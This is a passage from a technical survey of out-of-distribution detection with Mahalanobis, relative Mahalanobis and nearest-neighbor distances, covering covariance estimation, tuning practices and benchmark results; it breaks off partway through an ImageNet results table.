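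Lee and colleagues suggest from this result that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But the converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier specifies only the probability of each class given the features, and those probabilities are compatible with any overall distribution of the features.

To see the problem, suppose the second coordinate in the two-class example is either −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability in both classes, instead of Gaussian. Its mean and variance are still 0 and 0.25, so the class means, the covariance, the best classifier and every MD score stay the same. No training example has a second coordinate near 0, yet the point (0, 0) still has an MD of 0, the most familiar score possible.

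The term that cancels in the derivation also makes (0, 100) far away in the example. Training a softmax classifier does not require the features to match that term, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the distance is correct.

The same reasoning limits the evidence that Lee and colleagues offer for their model. Using a 34-layer ResNet, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and found about the same accuracy as with softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This supports the placement of the class means, but the accuracy would also be unchanged in the altered example, where the Gaussian model is wrong. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected that it justified neither the Gaussian assumption nor the shared covariance.

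Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that it is implausible for all classes to share one covariance. The final layer takes inner products between features and class weights, so it separates classes mostly by direction. The classes then tend to form elongated clouds that extend from the origin in different directions, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's two-feature network trained on MNIST. No single covariance matrix can describe all of these clouds. Feature lengths may also fit a Gaussian poorly, which is one reason Mahalanobis++ L2-normalizes the features.

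### Why low-variance directions matter most

If the Gaussian model is wrong, the detector's success needs another explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi look for it in the eigenvectors of S, the perpendicular directions along which the within-class deviations are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along eigenvector u_i. With y_i = u_i · (z − μ_c) as the coordinate along that direction, the squared distance becomes

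d_c = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean along one direction. In the two-class example, the eigenvectors are the two axes and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25. A shift along the second axis therefore adds 16 times as much to the score as a shift of the same length along the first.

Over the training images, y_i² averages λ_i, so every direction contributes 1 to the squared distance on average, however small its variance. With 512 features, the squared distance of a training image from its own class mean averages exactly 512. The few directions that contain most of the variance account for only a small part of that total. An unfamiliar image that deviates slightly along many low-variance directions can therefore score high even if its Euclidean distance is ordinary.

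Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much different directions in feature space contribute to the Mahalanobis detector, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD data. The full distance had an AUROC of 93.9%. The nine directions with the largest variance gave 88.1% on their own, slightly below the 89.3% of Euclidean distance. The other 503 directions gave 94.1%, so leaving out the nine did not reduce the AUROC.

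These low-variance directions are of little use for classification. In a related test, Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the directions without subtracting the class means and trained a linear classifier on them. Its accuracy was 94.1% with the top nine directions, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it was only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. They also fitted a single Gaussian to all the features without labels, and its AUROC was again 93.9%. On this pair of datasets, the detector works mostly because of information that the classifier barely uses, not because of the link with softmax that motivated it.

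### Estimation error

The weights on low-variance directions are the most sensitive to estimation error. According to *Covariance estimation*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, the usual sample covariance estimates eigenvalues poorly, which makes its inverse inaccurate.

Suppose there are 2,000 independent features, each with variance 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues estimated from 5,000 examples will range from about 0.14 to 2.66. The distance divides by these estimates, so the direction with the smallest estimate gets about seven times its proper weight, and the direction with the largest gets a little over a third. With 50,000 examples, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.44.

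The fitted Gaussian also matches its own training examples better than new ones. In this setting, the squared distance averages 2,000 for the 5,000 training examples but about 3,340 for new examples from the same distribution. A threshold set on the training examples would therefore reject far too many new ID inputs, so the threshold needs to be set on held-out ID data.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) estimates from simulations with 2,000 features that OOD inputs stand out only at an unsquared distance above 62 with 5,000 training examples, or above 50 with 20,000.

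They also moved the center of the OOD data 8 units from the ID mean. After correcting for the number of test points, the distance separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 71% with 5,000 training examples and 75% with 50,000. Their conclusion that it could not separate the groups with 5,000 examples is too strong, because their measure of separation divides the gap between the average distances by its standard error. That measure grows with the number of test points, which they increased along with the number of training examples.

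Even with a perfectly known covariance, the detector would reach only about 76%, because the shift adds 64 on average to a squared distance whose standard deviation is already 63. Most of the difficulty in this simulation therefore comes from summing random variation over 2,000 directions rather than from estimation error.

Estimation error hurts the detector most when there are about as many training examples as features. In another simulation with 2,000 features, Maciejewski and colleagues used two classes with 1,000 training examples each, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to about 50%, which is chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbors, stayed above 80% on the same data. With 10,000 examples per class, Mahalanobis distance nearly matched the local outlier factor.

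Lee and colleagues report that their detector still works well when the network is trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but with 512 features, that is still almost ten images per feature.

### Pseudo-inverse and shrinkage

When there are fewer training examples than features, the covariance matrix S has some zero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions no weight. The detector then ignores any deviation along directions in which the training examples did not vary, although such a deviation may be the clearest sign of an unfamiliar input.

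Shrinkage is usually a better remedy. It mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_α = (1 − α) S + α λ̄ I

Here λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage moves every eigenvalue toward the average, which raises the smallest ones and makes the matrix invertible. In the two-class example, λ̄ is 2.125. With α = 0.1, the eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 become 3.81 and 0.44. The score of (2, 0) rises from 1 to 1.05, while that of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 9.1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data by minimizing the expected squared error of the covariance estimate.

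Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, separated the effect of a poor covariance estimate from that of poor features. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to classify requests to a digital assistant from 60 examples, five per class. When they estimated the covariance from those examples and used its pseudo-inverse, the AUROC for detecting other kinds of request was 85.0%. It rose to 98.9% when they kept the network fixed and estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples. The features were therefore good enough, and the covariance estimate was the main problem.

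Those 30,000 examples would not be available in practice, but shrinkage recovered much of the loss without them. In the main comparison, α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4%. Keeping only the feature variances, without their correlations, gave 93.9%, and softmax confidence gave 92.1%. On another dataset, with 1,500 examples in total, shrinkage made no difference.

The tied covariance is not always the best choice, even with more training data. Maciejewski and colleagues compared four versions of the distance on two image networks, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows the AUROC of each version. The diagonal version uses only the feature variances of each class.

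| ID data | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Tied | One matrix per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The tied version did worst on both near-OOD pairs. Each network had 50,000 training images for at most about 2,000 features, so estimation error alone is unlikely to explain the result. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to correct this weakness by subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian.

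Recent methods differ in how they handle low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (2026) removes them and keeps only the directions with the largest variance, on the grounds that the inverse covariance magnifies noise in the others. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest the opposite approach, since their detector could do without the directions with the largest variance. Which approach works better probably depends on the features and on how many examples are available to estimate the small eigenvalues. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and finds limits to what it can fix when the useful information lies in high-variance directions.

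Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, address a different error, in which a few unusual training images can inflate the variance along some direction and make OOD inputs in that direction look ordinary. For each test input, they take the part r of its feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions, and replace S with S − rrᵀ. This lowers the estimated variance along r, so the distance becomes more sensitive in that direction. They report better detection than earlier methods in most of their tests on CIFAR and ImageNet networks.

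### The 2018 results and input perturbation

Lee and colleagues' best-known results come from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD data. They report the share of OOD images rejected, which is 100% minus FPR95.

| Detector | SVHN images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 93.9% |
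| With input perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance rejected 22 percentage points more of the house numbers than softmax confidence did, but far fewer than ODIN did. The two additions raised the rejection rate by another 42 points. One of them fits a separate set of Gaussians at each of several layers and combines the scores in a weighted sum.

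Input perturbation, which ODIN also uses in another form, changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ MD(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ MD(x) shows how the distance changes with each pixel. The detector changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same small amount ε, in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. It then computes the distance again for the altered image x̂. This step is the reverse of a typical adversarial attack because it makes the image's features more typical of a training class. It requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each image.

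The perturbation lowers the distance for every image, so it helps only if the distance falls more for ID images than for OOD images. For small ε, the distance falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, so the gap between the two groups widens when this sum is larger for ID images. Lee and colleagues show that perturbation improves detection but, as one of the NIPS reviewers pointed out, they don't explain why ID images should respond more strongly.

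### Tuning on unfamiliar images

The two additions require choosing a step size ε and a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues chose these using a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, with the OOD images taken from the same dataset as those in the test. The 96.4% figure is therefore for a detector tuned to recognize house numbers in particular. The same NIPS reviewer objected that a detector with this information is solving an ordinary two-class problem. ODIN's settings were tuned in the same way, so the comparison was fair, but neither result shows how well the method would work on an unexpected kind of input.

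Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how well such tuning carries over to other OOD data. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method had an AUROC of 98.2% on Tiny ImageNet when tuned on Tiny ImageNet, but only 58.4% when tuned on SVHN. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs, the AUROC fell from 98.2% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. The drop was much smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and almost absent for one trained on SVHN.

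Lee and colleagues recognized this problem and offered an alternative that needs no OOD images. They replaced the OOD validation images with adversarial examples, which they made by moving each pixel of an ID image a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table shows the share of OOD images their full method rejected with a ResNet-34 after this tuning, which softmax confidence does not require.

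| ID data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial examples | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 20.4% |

The method still beats softmax confidence by a wide margin, but on CIFAR-100 with SVHN it loses more than half of its detections. Lee and colleagues also state that their method, tuned on adversarial examples, outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images. This holds in 15 of their 18 tests. SVHN is the OOD data in the other three, including the best-known pair, where ODIN rejected 86.6% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis detector rejected 75.8%.

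The results of later comparisons also depend on the tuning data. In *IGEOOD* (2022), Gomes, Alberge and colleagues report that their detector rejected 11.2% more OOD images on average than Lee and colleagues' detector when tuned on OOD data, but only 2.5% more when tuned on adversarial examples. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes adversarial tuning as the more realistic test.

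Other researchers have avoided the choice. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) weights all layers equally and sets the perturbation size without OOD data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses only the penultimate layer, because the layer weights cannot be chosen properly when the OOD data is unknown. Newer detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) also start from the plain distance on penultimate-layer features, with a tied covariance. The 2018 figure for that version is 54.5%, not 96.4%.

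## What does the relative Mahalanobis distance correct?

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) corrects for random variation in many uninformative directions, which hides a near-OOD input's real difference in a few others. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance from the plain one, measured to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without labels.

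### The failure on near-OOD images

Ren and colleagues trained a 640-feature Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 75%, below the 80.1% of softmax confidence. To find out why, they split the distance into its terms y_i²/λ_i, one for each eigenvector of the within-class covariance S, and compared each term's average on ID and OOD test images.

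In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the terms were clearly larger for the CIFAR-10 images. In the other directions, the averages were about the same for both datasets, but those directions still add random variation to the sum.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how much harm this can do. It has two classes and 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means are −1 and 1 along the first feature and zero along all others. The OOD points have means of −3 and 3 along that feature, each eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so the first feature alone separates them from the ID points almost perfectly. Yet the Mahalanobis distance over all 1,024 features has an AUROC of only 83.1%.

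As in Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation, random variation across many features hides the shift. The shift adds 8² = 64 to the average squared distance, but the squared distances of ID points have a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,024), or about 45.

### Subtracting a background Gaussian

RMD needs one more mean and one more covariance matrix. Let μ_0 and S_0 be the mean and covariance of all the training features, ignoring the labels. The distance to this background Gaussian is

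MD_0(x) = (φ(x) − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_0)

and the relative distance is

RMD(x) = min_c d_c(x) − MD_0(x)

As with MD, a larger value means a less familiar input. The subtraction doesn't change which class is nearest, because MD_0 is the same for every class. It also adds no setting to tune.

RMD is a likelihood ratio in another form. If p_c is the fitted Gaussian density of class c and p_0 the background density, then

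d_c(x) − MD_0(x) = −2 log(p_c / p_0) + log(|S_0| / |S|)

The last term is the same for all inputs, so RMD is low when some class fits the features much better than the background does. An input that is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes has a low density under both Gaussians, so their ratio stays the same. Ren and colleagues took this idea from generative models, which can also fail at OOD detection when they use an input's raw density.

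In the simulation, RMD raised the AUROC to 100%. The 1,023 uninformative features nearly cancelled in the subtraction, and the score averaged about 0 for ID points and 56 for OOD points. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, RMD raised the AUROC from about 75% to 81%. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are more flexible density models, the same subtraction helped less, raising the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%.

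### Genomics, intent classification and fine-tuning

Among networks trained from scratch, RMD improved most over MD on DNA data. The inputs are bacterial DNA sequences of 250 letters, with ten classes for training and 60 other classes as OOD data. With a convolutional network, the AUROC was 53.1% for MD, 69.0% for RMD and 66.5% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where MD already worked fairly well, RMD raised the AUROC only from 88.5% to 89.7%.

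Ren and colleagues also tested networks pre-trained on other data, before and after fine-tuning (further training on the labeled ID data). For images, they used a vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. For text, they used the language model BERT on CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant in which the OOD requests have none of the known intents. For genomics, they pre-trained a similar model on DNA. The table shows AUROC.

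| Network and data | MD before | RMD before | MD after | RMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BERT, CLINC | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| BERT, genomics | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

RMD was better in every row before fine-tuning but kept its advantage only on genomics afterward. A third image network, BiT, has CIFAR-100 results that are identical to two decimal places before and after fine-tuning, probably because of a copying error.

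Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't distinguish the classes. Shrinking those features can't be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when a feature and its standard deviation shrink together. Fine-tuning must also make the shared features distinguish the classes, or move the OOD inputs so far that the remaining noise no longer matters.

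Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a similar pattern with ImageNet-1K as ID data. For a ViT trained only on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, RMD lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 64.1% to 45.1%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the plain distance was slightly better (40.5% against 42.5%). But RMD doesn't help every model that hasn't been fine-tuned. For DINOv2, which is trained on unlabeled images, it raised the FPR95 from 42.4% to 57.7%.

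### A distance that worsens during training

MD can also get worse while the classifier improves, as happened with the genomics network. After 50,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy was 82.2% and MD had an AUROC of 66.2%. By step 500,000, accuracy had risen to 85.7%, but MD's AUROC had fallen to 53.1%. RMD improved along with accuracy and then leveled off.

The same thing happened when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the DNA sequences. MD peaked at 77.5% early on and ended at 55.9%, while RMD ended at 72.0%. RMD therefore did not fully recover the performance of MD's early peak. However, stopping training at that peak would require OOD data to locate it, whereas RMD works well at the point where accuracy is highest.

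### What cancels exactly

Ren and colleagues describe the shared directions as nearly canceling. For some directions the cancellation is exact, and this follows from how the two covariance matrices are related. The overall covariance is the sum of the within-class and between-class covariances:

S_0 = S + B, with B = Σ_c π_c (μ_c − μ_0)(μ_c − μ_0)ᵀ

Here π_c is the share of training examples in class c. As Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, point out, B has rank at most C − 1 for C classes, because the weighted deviations of the class means from μ_0 add up to zero. The rest takes four steps:

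1. Multiply every feature vector by S^(−1/2). This is called whitening. It turns the within-class covariance into the identity matrix, and d_c becomes the ordinary squared distance to the class mean.
2. The overall covariance becomes I + B̃, where B̃ = S^(−1/2) B S^(−1/2). This matrix also has rank at most C − 1.
3. Use the eigenvectors of B̃ as axes, and let b_j be the eigenvalue for axis j. If t_j, m_cj and m_0j are the coordinates of the input, the class mean and the overall mean, then d_c − MD_0 = Σ_j [(t_j − m_cj)² − (t_j − m_0j)² / (1 + b_j)].
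4. If b_j is zero, every class mean has the same coordinate as the overall mean along that axis. Both terms in the bracket are then equal, so they cancel however far the input lies from the training data.

RMD therefore depends on at most C − 1 directions. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that is nine out of 512. The result requires only that both covariances come from the same training features, which don't have to be Gaussian. Applying shrinkage to each matrix separately would make the cancellation approximate.

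In the original coordinates, RMD depends on the features only through the products (μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(x). The vectors S⁻¹(μ_i − μ_j) are the weight differences of the softmax classifier derived from the Gaussian model in the previous section, so RMD depends on exactly the same feature directions as that classifier. A trained network's weights can differ somewhat from that classifier's, so its softmax output depends on only approximately the same directions.

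In the two-class example, the overall mean is (2, 0) and the overall covariance is diag(8, 0.25). The second coordinate cancels, which leaves

RMD = min(z₁², (z₁ − 4)²) / 4 − (z₁ − 2)² / 8

| Feature vector | Softmax confidence | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 16 | −0.5 |
| (0, 100) | 0.88 | 40,000 | −0.5 |
| (−20, 0) | 0.9999999997 | 100 | 39.5 |

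RMD is −0.5 at (0, y) for every y, so, like softmax, it can't detect a shift along the second axis. The two differ at (−20, 0), where softmax confidence is almost 1 but RMD is high. Far from the means, the squared distance along an axis contributes b_j / (1 + b_j) times as much to RMD as to MD. In this example b is 1 along the first axis, so RMD grows about half as fast as MD there.

The benchmark results are consistent with RMD and softmax confidence using similar information on near-OOD data. In Ren and colleagues' tests of CIFAR networks trained from scratch, RMD was ahead by less than one percentage point. For the fine-tuned genomics model, both methods had an AUROC of 72.0%.

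### What this predicts for far-OOD inputs

RMD should do worse than MD if an unfamiliar input differs from the training data mainly in directions that the classes share. Suppose the OOD points in Ren and colleagues' simulation kept the class means of −1 and 1 on the first feature and moved two units along the second instead. MD would still have an AUROC of about 83%, but RMD would do no better than chance.

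*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows that RMD approximates a score for the probability that an input belongs to a new class, under a model where the means of new and known classes come from the same Gaussian. The approximation is close when each class has many examples and the class means are far apart compared with the spread within a class.

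Under this assumption, a new class differs from the known classes in the same directions in which the known classes differ from one another. That is plausible for a new kind of animal among photographs of animals, but less so for house numbers or patterned surfaces. RMD should therefore be weakest on far-OOD inputs.

Linderman and colleagues' benchmark results support only part of this prediction. The benchmark used a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and a ViT with 768 features for ImageNet. The table shows AUROC.

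| ID data | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.9% | 80.2% | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 79.0% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The gain from RMD was smaller on far-OOD data in all three cases, but RMD never did worse on average. Far-OOD images must therefore also differ in the directions that separate the classes. Missing features are a plausible reason, because they tend to place an image between the classes, where RMD is high, as at (2, 0) in the example.

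The ImageNet row doesn't test the exact cancellation, because with 1,000 classes and 768 features the class means can differ in every direction. When they do, RMD only reduces the weight of directions in which the classes differ little. Far from the means, a direction with b = 0.1 keeps 9% of its MD weight, while one with b = 10 keeps 91%.

Janiak and colleagues give results for each OOD set on 22 networks, most of which also have fewer features than classes. The results don't divide cleanly between near and far OOD sets. The last column is the average change in FPR95 from MD to RMD, so a negative number means RMD did better on average.

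| OOD set | Networks where RMD was better | Networks where RMD was worse | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 17 | 5 | −4.4 |
| SSB-hard (near) | 5 | 17 | +1.9 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 11 | 9 | −3.7 |
| Textures (far) | 12 | 10 | −2.5 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 12 | 9 | −4.0 |

A few networks without ImageNet-1K fine-tuning account for much of the average improvement. The SSB-hard row is hard to interpret because of the dataset's large share of ID objects, but on NINCO, which is free of them, RMD helped most networks.

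Some individual networks match the prediction. For a large ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, RMD lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 32.2% to 27.2% but raised it on Textures from 20.5% to 29.9%. Müller and Hein similarly found that for ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, RMD was better on NINCO but worse on all three far-OOD sets. Across their 44 networks, the two distances were nearly equal, with an average FPR95 of 42.5% for MD and 41.8% for RMD, and MD did better than RMD with L2 normalization.

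### Which directions carry the signal

MD_0, the term that RMD subtracts, can be a good detector on its own. Kamoi and Kobayashi call it the marginal Mahalanobis distance and found that it did as well as the original class-based distance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On near-OOD data, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 83.8% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only 52.9% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Subtracting MD_0 makes sense in the last case, where it contains almost no information about which images are OOD, but on SVHN the subtraction removes part of a useful signal.

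Kamoi and Kobayashi also defined a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums the terms y_i²/λ_i over only some of the eigenvectors. In their SVHN test, described in the previous section, the low-variance directions were enough. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. When they used only the highest-variance directions, the AUROC peaked at 79.7% with 76 directions and fell as they added more. Leaving out the highest-variance directions instead also lowered the AUROC. RMD slightly exceeded the peak, and it does not require choosing how many directions to keep, which would be difficult without OOD data.

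These results don't conflict, because they involve different OOD images. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD for CIFAR-100, so they are likely to vary in the same ways as the training classes. House numbers also differ from the training images in ways that have little to do with the classes.

If low-variance directions contain information that softmax ignores, the plain distance should complement a confidence score. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by combining Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, using several layers and input perturbation. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, tuned the detectors on SVHN and tested them on Tiny ImageNet. ODIN had an AUROC of 82.9%, Mahalanobis distance 87.8% and the combination 98.3%. RMD probably complements a confidence score less well, because it discards many of the directions that softmax ignores.

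Janiak and colleagues extended the direction-by-direction analysis to recent ImageNet networks. For each eigenvector of S, they measured how much larger the average term y_i²/λ_i was for OOD images than for ID images. They then recomputed FPR95 using only the K highest-variance directions, and again using only the K lowest-variance directions.

Some networks came close to their best result with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. The ViT trained on ImageNet-21K got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. Large average differences didn't guarantee good detection, because detection also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. One version of BEiTv2 had larger differences than another in many directions but no better FPR95.

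The ViT result is compatible with the large improvement that RMD brought for the same network. The weight RMD gives a direction depends on b_j, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, rather than on low variance itself. A direction with little variance inside each class can still separate the classes well, and RMD then keeps most of its weight. Ren and colleagues ordered the 120 directions in their analysis by within-class variance alone, so these need not be the directions that RMD keeps.

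Yang and colleagues found evidence that the discarded directions can contain a signal. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections, each from a single domain such as tissue slides or satellite photographs, and measured the part of each feature vector that lies outside the main class-separating subspace. This part was larger on average for OOD images than for ID images in 38 of 40 data splits. Their subspace comes from the leading eigenvectors of S_0, so it only approximates the directions that RMD keeps. They also argue that training on a single domain suppresses the remaining directions for both ID and OOD images, which weakens the plain distance too.

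*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) makes an even narrower selection for near-OOD detection. It projects each feature vector onto 16 directions along which the predicted class's activations are concentrated, and measures Mahalanobis distance only within those directions, using that class's covariance. The method is meant to supplement other detectors.

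## How does nearest-neighbor distance work without a Gaussian?

The nearest-neighbor detector stores the training features instead of fitting a Gaussian to them, and rejects an input when too few stored features lie close to it. It does not need to estimate a covariance matrix, and a class can have any shape in feature space. Sun and colleagues introduced the version that most later studies use for comparison.

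### The algorithm

The detector needs a trained network, its training images and a number k. It makes no use of class labels.

1. Pass every training image through the network, divide its feature vector by its norm, and store the result: z_i = φ(x_i) / ‖φ(x_i)‖.
2. Normalize the features of the new image in the same way to get z.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these distances as the score, r_k(z).
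5. Reject the image if r_k(z) exceeds a threshold that 95% of held-out ID images stay below.

Normalized vectors all have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. As *OODD* (2025) points out, ranking by distance is therefore the same as ranking by cosine similarity. Without normalization, FPR95 on one of Sun and colleagues' ImageNet networks was 61 points worse.

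The same search also works on unnormalized features, such as those in the two-class example. With 10,000 training examples and k = 50, the 50th nearest neighbor is about 0.13 away from (2, 0) and about 1.1 away from (0, 2). Euclidean distance now ranks the two points correctly without a covariance matrix, because the flat clouds have few training points near (0, 2).

Nearest-neighbor distance also works on the altered example, in which the second coordinate is always −0.5 or 0.5 and Mahalanobis distance misses the empty gap at (0, 0). The 50th nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is 0.50 away, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary point (0, 0.5), so a kNN detector can flag (0, 0).

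### From a distance to a density

The distance to the k-th neighbor amounts to an estimate of how densely the training data fills the space around a point. A ball centered on the point and just reaching its k-th neighbor contains k of the n training features, or a share of k/n. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, this share equals the density times the ball's volume. Dividing by the volume gives the estimate in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026):

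p̂(z) = k / (n · c_d · r_k(z)^d)

Here d is the number of dimensions and c_d is the volume of a ball with radius 1. In the two-class example, the estimate at (2, 0) is 50 / (10,000 · π · 0.13²), or about 0.094, close to the true density of 0.097. The ball around a point is smaller where training points are denser.

Normalized vectors with m coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so Sun and colleagues use m − 1 as the exponent. With 512 features, a 1% larger distance lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. The density values are therefore very unreliable, but the detector uses only their order, which is the reverse of the order of the distances.

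### The equivalence theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k gives the same decisions as an estimated version of the Bayes classifier, the best possible rule when the densities are known. Suppose a share ε of the test inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z))

The classifier accepts the input if this probability is at least β. The detector's equivalence to it follows in four steps:

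1. Assume that the OOD density is a constant c₀ wherever the estimated ID density is below some cutoff t, and zero elsewhere.
2. Above the cutoff, p_out is zero, so the estimated probability of ID is 1 and the classifier accepts.
3. Below the cutoff, the classifier accepts only if the ID density is at least βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)). Sun and colleagues set t to exactly this value, so the classifier rejects everything below it.
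4. The estimated ID density falls as r_k grows, so "density at least t" means the same as "r_k at most some radius". That radius is the detector's threshold.

The result follows almost directly from the choice of t, and it applies to a classifier that uses the estimated density rather than the true one. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on the estimation error that shrinks, apart from constants, like (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + k^(−1/2). For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.99. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10^511 times k training images. The bound therefore offers no practical guarantee at these sizes, although it is pessimistic if the features vary mainly along a few directions.

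The assumption that OOD features are evenly spread is a more serious limitation. If they are not, the best rule compares the ID density with the OOD density at each point, and a fixed cutoff on the ID density alone can be wrong. Real OOD features are probably not evenly spread. Dietterich and Guyer found them near the center of the feature space, between the known classes. Under feature collapse, they lie where training features are dense. These are the hardest cases, and the theorem excludes them by assuming that no OOD features exist there.

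Sun and colleagues model OOD data as evenly spread to express a lack of knowledge about it. They describe their theory as a complement to tests on particular datasets. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares each class density with a background Gaussian instead of a constant.

### The 2022 results with ordinary training

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual cross-entropy loss and used k = 50. The five OOD sets included two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN. The table shows FPR95.

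| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.7% | 45.2% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy score | 54.4% | 10.2% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 67.7% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| kNN distance | 28.0% | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on three of the five sets. It did worse on average because it accepted most of the LSUN and Places365 images, while kNN didn't fail that badly on any set.

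The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and k = 1,000. SUN is another set of scene photographs.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
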